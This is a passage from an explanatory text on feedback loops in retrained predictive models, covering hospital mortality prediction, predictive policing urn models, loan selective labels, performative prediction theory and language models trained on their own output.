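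Williams and colleagues ran their model on old records, so nobody at the hospital acted on its predictions. In live use, a high score might persuade staff to admit a borderline patient. The hospital would then record an admission, and the next model would treat that patient as one who had needed a bed.

### Wrong predictions that come true

In intensive care, a wrong prediction of death can help cause the death. Doctors who believe the prediction may switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, which aims only to relieve suffering, and the patient may then die of a treatable condition. The hospital correctly records a death, and the next model trained on that record learns to predict death for similar patients.

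In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop with MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays between 1996 and 2019, with 47 features each. About 10% of the patients died.

They took the recorded outcomes as the truth and then changed some of them. Whenever the current model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they relabelled that patient as a death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. They left all other labels unchanged. A wrong prediction of survival has no effect in their scenario because they assume that such a patient would die with or without treatment. This assumption leaves out patients who die because a low risk score led doctors to neglect them.

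The rule can change a large share of the labels. Let $m$ be the true death rate, $f$ the false positive rate (the share of true survivors for whom the model predicts death) and $q$ the doctors' trust. Then

$$\text{recorded death rate} = m + (1-m)\,f\,q$$

Adam and colleagues started most of their models at a false positive rate of 20%. With a true death rate of 10% and full trust in the model, the recorded death rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. Nearly two thirds of the recorded deaths are of patients who would have survived without the model.

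After every update, Adam and colleagues reset the model's threshold so that it would again flag the chosen share of recorded survivors. This doesn't stop wrong flags from increasing, because the patients whom the model wrongly flagged last time no longer count as survivors. Suppose that the chosen share is 20% and that each new batch has 1,000 patients, of whom 900 would survive without the model. Suppose also that doctors always follow the model, that it always ranks patients in the same order, and that engineers choose each threshold from the latest batch alone. In the first batch, the model flags 180 of the 900, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. The engineers then lower the threshold until the model also flags 20% of those 720, or 144 more patients. In the next batch, the model therefore flags 324 of the 900.

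| Batch | True survivors flagged | True false positive rate | Rate the engineers aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 of 900 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 324 of 900 | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 439 of 900 | 49% | 20% |
| 4 | 531 of 900 | 59% | 20% |

The AUC does not change in this example because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. When Adam and colleagues repeatedly updated a logistic regression and tested it on patients whose labels they had not altered, its AUC also stayed stable while its false positive rate kept rising. The rise was slower than in the table because they chose thresholds from old and new data together. Leaving the threshold fixed made the loop worse, presumably because a model trained on more recorded deaths gives everyone a higher score.

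AUC did fall for some other types of model. Adam and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on the earliest two years of data and followed them to 2019. A model updated every year did much better than one that was never updated when there was no loop, but worse when there was one. An owner who doesn't know whether a loop exists therefore can't tell whether an update will help.

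The choice of training data also affected how fast the false positive rate rose. Adam and colleagues compared small adjustments to the weights with complete refits, and recent data with everything collected so far. The rate rose fastest when they adjusted the weights using only the latest batch, and refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. It rose most slowly when they kept the original training data, whose labels no model had influenced. Earlier researchers had recommended refitting on the past year because it adapted fastest when the same hospital changed its record system in 2008. Discarding old data can therefore help a model adapt to changes in the world, but it is a bad choice when the model has changed the labels.

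Doctors who sometimes overrule the model slow the feedback loop. When Adam and colleagues lowered the simulated doctors' trust in the model from 100% to between 50% and 90%, the false positive rate rose more slowly. They also made trust fall as the model's false positive rate on the original training data rose. This helped with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but not with random forests. The random forests' thresholds rose so much during the updates that the forests made fewer false positives on the old data, so the simulated doctors trusted them more.

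### What slows the damage

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the same researchers looked for design choices that would make a model less vulnerable. They used neural networks of different sizes and mostly assumed full trust, as a worst case. Besides the intensive-care records, they used datasets on income and credit risk.

Developers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which balances how many positives a model finds against how many of its flags are right. On the intensive-care data, that threshold gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, had a slightly lower F1 score at first but better average performance after 2002. Adam and colleagues suggest simulating several updates before deployment and choosing the threshold that performs best across all of them. If there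 is too little data for that, they suggest using the lowest false positive rate that clinicians find acceptable.

With clean labels and enough data, a network with four hidden layers outperformed logistic regression. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, however, the loop damaged the network much faster, because it could fit the altered labels more closely. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training examples, reduced the damage substantially. At an initial rate of 10%, the size of the network made no clear difference.

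Updating the model more often did not make things worse if the builders kept all their old data, but it did if they used a sliding window that discarded the oldest records, because altered labels then made up a growing share of the remaining data.

In both papers, the most effective remedy on the intensive-care data was to drop, before each update, every new patient the model had flagged. In the 2020 simulations, this came close to the ideal of removing only the altered labels. Dropping a random selection of the excess recorded deaths did nearly as well. However, dropping flagged patients improved AUC on these data even without a feedback loop, so the benefit may not come entirely from removing bad labels. Once flagged patients are dropped, the only deaths left in the new data are ones the model failed to predict. The method works only if the builders still have older records that show what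 a high-risk patient looks like.

Finding the individual altered labels is much harder. In the 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues tested several methods for finding suspicious training examples. All did better than chance at finding randomly mislabelled people in the income data, but they were worse at finding labels that the model had altered, and on the credit data none did better than chance. An altered label doesn't stand out from similar examples the way a random mistake tends to, because the model had already placed that person among the positives.

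A method that weights each example according to whether it helps the model on a clean dataset came second on the intensive-care records. But it did worse than ordinary training when there was no feedback loop, because it slowed the model's learning from new data. A simple correction for the known false positive rate was less effective on these records but easy to apply.

Doctors could also supply outside labels by judging cases, but Adam and colleagues warn against asking them after they have seen the prediction, because it may have swayed them. They propose recording a doctor's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, to measure its influence. They would do this for only a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting the ward, and would exclude cases in which the prediction seems unreliable from the next update.

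### Correct predictions that treatment prevents from coming true

A useful medical model has the opposite problem. When it correctly warns that a patient is in danger, doctors treat the patient, who recovers. The record then pairs every sign of high risk with a good outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson et al., 2021) shows that a model retrained on such records underestimates the danger.

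Retraining a model on data it has influenced can be compared to flu vaccination. A risk model fitted to data from an unvaccinated population shows that flu is dangerous, so health officials vaccinate widely. The following year's data contain few flu cases, and a model fitted to them seems to show that vaccination is unnecessary.

In symbols, the original model $\rho_0$ and its replacement $\rho_1$ estimate two different quantities:

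$$\rho_0(x) \approx \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x], \qquad \rho_1(x) \approx \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(\rho_0)]$$

Here $X$ stands for the patient's features before any treatment, $Y$ is 1 if the bad outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{do}(\rho_0)$ means that somebody calculates the original score and gives it to people who can act on it. The new model estimates the risk for patients whose doctors can see the old score. If the hospital then replaces the old score with the new one, doctors no longer see the old score, so the estimate describes conditions that no longer hold. Liley and colleagues call this "naive" updating.

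For example, suppose 40% of patients with a certain condition will need emergency care within a year without treatment, and treatment cuts this to 10%. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Each December, the hospital retrains the model on only that year's patients.

| Year | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Patients who need emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10% |
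| 2 | 10% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | No | 40% |

Every second year, 300 in every 1,000 of these patients need emergency care that treatment would have prevented. The model also ranks patients wrongly in those years. If another group has a risk of 20% and never receives the treatment, its predicted risk in the year-2 model is twice that of the group whose real risk is 40%. Training on all past years together would make the predictions swing less, but the model would then predict an average of the risk with treatment and the risk without it.

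If doctors respond gradually, the predictions may settle. Suppose treatment cuts the 40% risk by a proportion equal to the predicted risk, so that a prediction of 40% cuts it by 40%, to 24%. The next prediction is 24%, which leads to less treatment and a risk of 30.4%. The swings get smaller until the predictions settle at about 28.6%. That figure is accurate when doctors act on it, because 28.6% of patients then need emergency care. But a patient who declines treatment because 28.6% seems tolerable has a risk of 40%. Liley and colleagues prove that, when higher scores always lead to more intervention and more intervention always lowers risk, the predictions either settle or end up alternating between two values, depending on how strongly people respond.

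A loop of this kind can also make a better modelling method look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated patients with two features, one of which doctors could change. Their first model was crude and gave every patient one of two risk levels. They replaced it with a logistic regression, which had exactly the right form for the simulated risks. Without any intervention, the crude model's average error was 0.124 and the better model's was 0.056. When doctors acted on the crude model's scores before the hospital collected the new training data, the better model's error was 0.197. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 might go back to the crude model. The simulated interventions were very strong and could move a patient's feature by as much as three standard deviations, so the simulation shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how much accuracy hospitals lose.

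The loop can arise whenever the records omit what happened between prediction and outcome. In another of Liley and colleagues' examples, a model links a drug to a higher risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. The model's features come from January, when the patients were still on the drug, and its labels come from the rest of the year, when they weren't, so the drug appears fairly safe in the next model. If the records showed who stopped taking it and when, a statistician could separate the drug's effect from the doctors' response.

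Ordinary medical care can mislead a model in the same way. Adam and colleagues mention a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated those patients more intensively, so fewer of them died.

### How much averted outcomes could matter

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate treatment that prevents some predicted deaths. Whenever a model correctly predicted a death, they changed the label to survival with some probability. They then retrained the model and set its threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths.

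The researchers measured specificity, the share of negatives that a model correctly leaves unflagged. In the final, published version of the study, a model that predicts death lost between 9% and 39% of its original specificity after one round of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). In one case from the 2022 version, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 even though doctors had averted only 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted.

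That drop seems too large for so few averted deaths, and part of it may have another cause. In their main simulations, Vaid and colleagues also relabeled 1% of correctly predicted survivors as deaths, to represent patients neglected because of a low score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model catches 90 of them. Averting 5% of those 90 deaths changes four or five labels. At a specificity of 0.44, the model also correctly clears 396 survivors, and relabeling 1% of them adds about four deaths. These added deaths are among the patients who seemed safest, so a model that must catch 90% of all recorded deaths may have to flag many more people. They report that retraining also damaged the model when they left neglect out, but the headline range doesn't isolate the effect of successful treatment.

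One model can distort the labels used to train another. Kidney injury in intensive care often leads to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths. Vaid and colleagues trained a new model to predict death on records from a hospital where a kidney model was already in use, and its specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would have been without the kidney model. People building such a model might not know that the kidney model was in use. Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose predictions had led to treatment, and tried adding a feature to mark them, but neither method fully restored performance.

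Models that diagnose a patient's present condition are safer to retrain than models that predict future outcomes. Treatment can't change whether a bone was already broken when the patient had an X-ray, just as extra ads can't change what a searcher wanted when typing a query. But the hospital still needs to find out the correct diagnosis for every patient. If doctors order scans only for people with high scores, fractures in people with low scores won't appear in the training data.

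A single hospital could have both kinds of loop. Mistaken predictions of death might lead to some deaths while correct ones prevent others. The total number of deaths could stay almost the same, even though the model had changed many individual labels.

### Crime that police find only where they look

Police records include both crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover. A model that sends officers to a neighbourhood increases the number of crimes they discover there, even if the neighbourhood has no more crime than others.

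In New York City, for example, police recorded 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003. Arrests by the housing police alone rose from zero to 3,769. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research that attributes the change to a new enforcement strategy. A model trained on these records would have learned patterns created by the strategy as well as patterns in marijuana possession.

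Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this feedback loop in a 2016 study of Oakland, California. They took the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system that tells police where to patrol, and ran it on the city's records of drug crime. For comparison, they used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find more crime in the places they were sent, the algorithm chose those places more and more often.

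Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys provide information about it from outside police records. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which she considers reasonably likely to happen near home. Where drug users live matters to the claim that the original records were biased, but the feedback result doesn't depend on it, because the algorithm reacts to extra discovered crime wherever they live.

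### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the result with a simple model. One officer patrols two regions, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to the region it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

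Suppose first that the regions have the same crime rate. Even then, the department generally doesn't learn the correct equal division of patrols. The share of red balls settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final division is equally likely. If there are many balls at the start, the final division stays close to the original one. For example, if past policing had left 609 records for one region and 379 for the other, the first would receive about 62% of patrols indefinitely.

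If the crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols in the region with more crime tends to 100%. The theorem assumes that:

- each region starts with at least one ball, and the department keeps every ball
- the officer chooses a region with probability equal to its share of the balls
- an officer who visits a region discovers crime at that region's true, constant rate
- only discovered crimes enter the records.

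With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, region B has about 52% of the crime but eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose the balls are evenly divided at first. The officer visits both regions equally often but finds slightly more crime in B, so about 52% of new balls are black. This raises B's share of patrols, which raises its share of the next balls. At every stage, the odds that a new ball is black are 1.1 times the odds already in the urn, so B's share keeps rising toward 100%.

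The theorem gives the final result but not the time it takes, which can be very long when the rates are similar. For B's share to rise from a half to two thirds in this example, the number of red balls must first grow about a thousandfold. A police department with such similar regions would notice very little change. Ensign and colleagues found faster convergence using estimates for Oakland of 3.69 drug incidents a day in one region and 2.82 in another. They also removed 1% of the urn's balls each day to imitate a system that trains only on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first region's share of patrols converged to 100%, when it should have been 56.7%.

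That judgement depends on Ensign and colleagues' goal of giving each region the same share of police as it has of crime. A department that only wanted its officer to discover as many crimes as possible would always send them to the region with more crime. It would still be relying on records that greatly exaggerate the difference between the regions.

### What reported crime changes

Residents' reports reach the police no matter where the officer is patrolling, so they keep adding balls for a region that nobody patrols. Ensign and colleagues extend the urn model to include these reports, assuming that residents also report crime at its true rate. If two regions have crime rates of 10% and 20%, the second should receive 66.7% of patrols. For these regions, their formula gives the following long-run results.

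| Weight on reported crime | Weight on discovered crime | Patrols sent to the higher-crime region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 66.7% |

Including even a small amount of reported crime in the data prevents one region from receiving all the patrols, but the bias disappears only if discovered crime is ignored. With crime rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights on reported and discovered crime, the higher-crime region would get 53.6% of patrols instead of its proportional share of 52.4%, an error that hardly matters. The loop does the most harm when crime rates differ a lot between regions, which is also when a department has the most reason to use a predictive system.

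The feedback loop can also affect reported crime. Isaac cites a study of large American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. Policing can discourage reports too. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected. If patrols change how willing people are to call the police, both sources of data depend on where the model sent officers.

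### Correcting for where the officer went

Ensign and colleagues propose a small change to the urn. When the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls have different colours. If region A gets 90% of patrols, the department discards 90% of the crimes its officers discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B. Let $p$ be A's share of the balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the crime rates. The chances of adding a ball for each region on a given day are then

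$$\text{A: } p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p), \qquad \text{B: } (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

Both expressions contain $p(1-p)$, so new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ however the department divides its patrols. Statisticians use the same principle when a survey is more likely to reach some people than others. They usually keep all the answers and weight each in inverse proportion to the person's chance of selection, which wastes less data.

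In simulations, the corrected urn settled at the true ratio of crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to the records that go into PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm. When the data included reported crime, they filtered only the discovered incidents. PredPol's patrol rates had fluctuated wildly from one simulated year to the next, but after the correction they varied around the right value, still with a lot of noise.

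The correction accounts for how often officers visit a region, but not for what they do there. If they stop more people or make more arrests for the same behaviour in one neighbourhood, the filtered records will still overstate crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered or reported crime doesn't follow the true rate.

### Loans that nobody made

Lenders have a more extreme version of the same problem, since a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

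Retraining corrects some errors and preserves others. Suppose that a bank lends to anyone with a predicted default risk below 10%, and that teachers and self-employed builders both have a true risk of 5%. If the model estimates teachers' risk at 2%, the bank lends to them, sees that 5% default, and corrects the estimate at the next retraining. If the model estimates builders' risk at 15%, the bank rejects them all and never collects the repayment data that would correct the estimate, however much data it gathers about teachers.

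Retraining on a few loans approved by exception could even make the model worse. A loan officer may overrule the model because a builder has a wealthy guarantor or a long history with the bank. If the model has no feature for these advantages, retraining on such cases will lead it to underestimate the risk of lending to other builders.

The correction for police patrols gives more weight to records from regions that officers rarely visit, so it works only if every region has some chance of a visit. Under a strict cut-off, rejected applicants have no chance of a loan, so the bank has no repayment records to weight and can't use this correction. It would have to lend to some of the people its model rejects, or find out from other lenders whether they repaid.

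## When does repeated retraining settle, and on what?

In the hospital example, the predictions settled at 28.6% when doctors responded gradually, and alternated between 40% and 10% when doctors treated everyone above a threshold. Performative prediction, the theory of how models learn from data that their deployment changes, gives general conditions under which predictions settle or alternate.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a distribution map to describe how the world responds to a model. For every model that could be deployed, the map gives the distribution of features and outcomes that would follow. The model's owner doesn't know the map and sees only the data that follow the models actually deployed. The distribution depends only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times.

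Let $L(M', M)$ be the average loss, or prediction error, of a model $M'$ on the data that appear when $M$ is in use. Repeated risk minimisation is an idealised form of retraining. At each round, the owner replaces the current model $M_t$ with whichever model has the lowest loss on $M_t$'s data:

$$M_{t+1} = \arg\min_{M'} L(M', M_t)$$

### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively stable model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data has played out. In symbols, for every alternative $M'$,

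$$\text{stable: } L(M,M) \le L(M',M), \qquad \text{optimal: } L(M,M) \le L(M',M')$$

A model $M$ is stable if it does at least as well as every other model on the data that $M$ produces, and optimal if it does at least as well as every other model when each is evaluated on the data it would produce itself.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose a bank has two equal-sized groups of applicants. If it predicted a 50% chance of default for everybody, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would default. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the true default rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction, perhaps because the bank adjusts its interest rates.

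| Model | Predicted default rates | Actual default rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3% and 36.7% | 63.3% and 36.7% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% and 30% | 65% and 35% | 0.230 |

The stable model accurately predicts the default rates it helps to cause. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two groups, which pushes their actual default rates further apart. This makes outcomes easier to predict and lowers the average error. If the bank retrained the optimal model, the next model would predict 65% and 35%, and later ones would approach the stable model. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the bank's riskier customers default more often under the optimal model than under the stable one.

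Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model are close together when the feedback is weak and the loss is strongly curved. Otherwise, they can be far apart, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites constructed cases in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

### How weak the feedback must be

For many common losses, a graph of the average loss against one of the model's weights is shaped like a bowl, and retraining moves the weight to the lowest point. Deploying a different model changes the data, which tilts the bowl and moves the lowest point. The same tilt moves that point much farther in a shallow bowl than in a steep, narrow one.

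Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity of the data to the model} \times \text{sensitivity of the loss's slope to the data}}{\text{curvature of the loss}} < 1$$

The first sensitivity is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the weights. The change in the data is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. If the whole ratio is 0.5, retraining two models whose weights differ by 1 produces models whose weights differ by at most 0.5, and retraining those produces models whose weights differ by at most 0.25.

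If the loss has no curvature, even very weak feedback can stop repeated retraining from settling. When the loss is a sloping straight line, it is lowest at one edge of the weight's permitted range, so retraining moves the weight there. A slight change in the data can reverse the slope, and the next retraining then moves the weight to the opposite edge.

A threshold can violate this condition, as it does the similar one for frozen models. In an example from the same paper, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The optimal prediction is one half, and its error is always one half.

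The condition guarantees that a loop will settle, but some loops settle without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people with ten features, three of which applicants could alter, such as the number of open credit lines. The simulated applicants changed these to look safer, which had no effect on whether they repaid. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but did not settle when they responded strongly. The researchers also tested a method that takes one small step toward better weights each round. It too settled under weak responses, even though none of the response strengths they tested met the theoretical condition for that method.

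Data that the model cannot affect make the condition easier to meet. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, divide the data into a share that responds to the model and a share that comes from outside the loop. If half the data come from outside, the other half can be twice as sensitive to the model and the condition still holds. But the outside data may drift, and the stable model then moves with them. Retraining lags behind it, and Lee and Zrnic's upper bound on the total extra loss grows with how far the stable model has moved. A large outside share therefore helps most when the outside data drift slowly.

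When the ratio is above 1, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that the general problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can find one. The problem is this hard even when the ratio is just above 1, the loss is squared and the data respond linearly. The hardness in this linear case depends on the weights having a limited range, because without limits, finding a stable model usually means solving a set of linear equations.

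An owner could try to lower the ratio by adding a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss rise more steeply around its minimum. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

### Retraining toward a stable signal

A penalty does much less harm in the model of strong feedback studied by Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt assumes that part of the outcome has nothing to do with the classifier. On a video platform, for example, the time that people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. For each video,

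$$\text{mean outcome} = \alpha f^* + \beta h$$

Here $f^*$ is the stable signal, such as quality, and $h$ is the deployed prediction. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal, and the retraining coefficient $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback.

The prediction that minimises average squared error for a video is its mean outcome. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, retraining therefore gives

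$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$$

This is the frozen-model recursion with $\beta$ in place of $\theta$, although the feedback now passes through the labels. As before, the predictions settle if $\beta$ is between −1 and 1, and the resting point is

$$f = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\,f^*$$

Each retraining multiplies the remaining error by $\beta$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.9, so the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal. The limit is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times the signal, so retraining converges to the video's exact quality. Removing 90% of the original error takes 22 rounds, after which 9.8% remains. A platform that retrained monthly would need almost two years, and one that retrained yearly would need more than two decades.

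The limit equals the signal here only because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ still at 0.9, the predictions would settle at five times the signal. They would match actual watch time, because the platform's promotion would have multiplied it by five, but they would be too high as a measure of the videos' quality.

### When feedback is too strong for plain retraining

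At $\beta$ = 1.2, each retraining increases the distance from the resting point by 20%. Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction to the loss. This pulls every prediction toward zero by dividing it by $1+\delta$:

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}, \qquad \text{with limit } \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*$$

The error is now multiplied by $\beta/(1+\delta)$ each round. With a penalty of 0.5, that factor is 0.8 and the limit is 0.1/0.3, or one third, of the signal. The table is for a video whose quality is worth 10 minutes but whose first prediction is 20 minutes. In every case, $\alpha$ is 0.1.

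| Retraining round | β = 0.9, no penalty | β = 1.2, no penalty | β = 1.2, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 31 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 57 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 150 | 5.1 |
| 22 | 11.0 | 1,375 | 3.5 |
| Limit | 10 | None | 3.3 |

The penalised model eventually ranks videos correctly, because its prediction for each one settles at a third of the video's quality, but it underestimates viewing time. For a video of quality 10, it predicts 3.3 minutes, while people watch for 0.1 × 10 + 1.2 × 3.3, or about 5 minutes. A platform could use these predictions to choose which video to show first, but not to forecast total viewing time.

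At this strength of feedback, a stable model exists without a penalty, but it is undesirable because it ranks the best videos last. The formula gives 0.1/(1 − 1.2), or −0.5, times the signal. Watch time can't be negative, but a classifier's log-odds can, and a model with reversed scores could in principle be consistent with the outcomes it caused.

Platforms that care only about rankings can instead rescale the scores to the same overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the direction of the scores then converges to that of the stable signal for any positive $\beta$, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. Convergence can take longer when the feedback is stronger.

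The owner may be able to calculate the resting point after two retrainings, without waiting for the process to reach it. In the first column of the table, the first three predictions are 20, 19 and 18.1. The second change is 0.9 times the first, so $\beta$ must be 0.9. The signal's contribution is then 19 − 0.9 × 20 = 1, and the resting point is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Similar results hold for classifiers. If the log-odds of a positive label equal $\alpha$ times a stable signal plus $\beta$ times the deployed log-odds, then the log-odds predicted by an unpenalized logistic regression follow the same recursion as it is retrained. In the commercial-intent example, retraining on clicks might therefore recover a signal that the ads team's rule did not create.

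The stable signal is whatever part of the label doesn't depend on the classifier, including any permanent bias, so it might not be commercial intent. If people often click on ads for celebrity gossip with no intention of buying anything, the retrained classifier will learn to predict those clicks.

### Training on a model's own output

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of real text and text generated by earlier models. If each training set contains 10% fresh real text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of real text shrinks by 10% each round. The gap still closes if the share of fresh text falls over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. Progress is much slower if developers keep all the old generated text in a growing pool. If a tenth of each addition is real, halving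 the remaining gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. With no fresh text, a model trained on unlimited data stays the same, but one trained on a finite sample of its own text can lose rare words and phrases that don't appear in the sample.

Hardt's calculation also assumes that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, allow it to add a bias of up to $\delta$ whenever the developers retrain it (this $\delta$ is not Hardt's penalty). If people label $m$ new examples per round and the model labels $k$, they prove that the total bias never exceeds

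$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the model supplies 80% of new labels, the limit is five times the bias of a single training run. The formula is again the sum of a geometric series, because each round of new data carries over a share $k/(m+k)$ of the old bias and retraining adds the bias of one more training run.

The way a model turns its probabilities into labels can make $\delta$ large. Suppose people have labelled two thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs "nurse" and one third "doctor". The most accurate classifier labels every new photograph "nurse". Once it has labelled as many photographs as people did, the share labelled "nurse" in the combined data rises from 67% to 83%. A model that chose labels at random, with probabilities of two thirds for "nurse" and one third for "doctor", would make more mistakes but keep the share at about 67%.

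Taori and Hashimoto found both patterns in experiments. They trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures showed dogs, then retrained it repeatedly, with the model providing 80% of the new labels. After about 90 rounds, it predicted "dog" only 0.8 percentage points more often. But a model that described people in photographs started with a large bias. In the activities they examined, it labelled 90% of the people as female when 70% were. After 16 rounds it labelled 97% as female, or 95% when it provided only half the new labels.

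They also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own sentence completions. When the model searched for the most probable completion, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it chose words at random from the more likely ones, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overfitting the model, so that its output resembled its training data more closely, reduced the final average for the first method from 5.7 to 0.8. It also made the text less coherent and more than doubled the rate at which the model repeated memorised passages.

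### Where the stable-signal result fails

For the main results, Hardt assumes unlimited data, continued coverage of every kind of case, and an affine response. In an affine response, the outcome is a fixed part plus a multiple of the deployed prediction.

With limited data, the uncertainty in a retrained model depends on the sampling error in every earlier round, as Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) prove in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*. In Hardt's recursion with $\beta$ at 0.9, independent errors of the same typical size in each round build up to about 2.3 times that size. This is tolerable if you wait for the process to settle, but the two-step shortcut is more sensitive to error. If sampling error changed the third prediction from 18.1 to 18.2, the calculated resting point would be 15 instead of 10. If the third prediction were 18.0, $\beta$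 would come out as 1, for which no resting point exists. Hardt's formula estimates $\beta$ by averaging over all items, which helps if they share the same $\beta$.

The ranking can be wrong when $\beta$ differs between videos. Suppose two videos are worth 10 and 8 minutes and $\alpha$ is 0.1 for both, but $\beta$ is 0.5 for the better one and 0.9 for the other because the platform promotes its category more aggressively. Their predictions settle at 2 and 8 minutes, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the limit need not point in the direction of the stable signal.

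Coverage matters because retraining can't correct predictions about cases that never appear in the data. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. In Hardt's model, a platform can show some videos a thousand times as often as others, since the best prediction for each video depends only on that video's own mean, but it must show every video sometimes. If a police department patrols only areas where its model predicts crime on more than 10% of visits, retraining won't correct a prediction below 10%, even for an area where patrols would find crime on 20% of visits.

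When a department trains on total crimes discovered, the stable signal in Hardt's equation is zero even while patrols continue. The total depends on the crime rate multiplied by the number of visits, so the crime rate acts as $\beta$. Residents' reports supply a stable signal, which is why even a few of them kept one region from receiving all the patrols in Ensign and colleagues' urn model.

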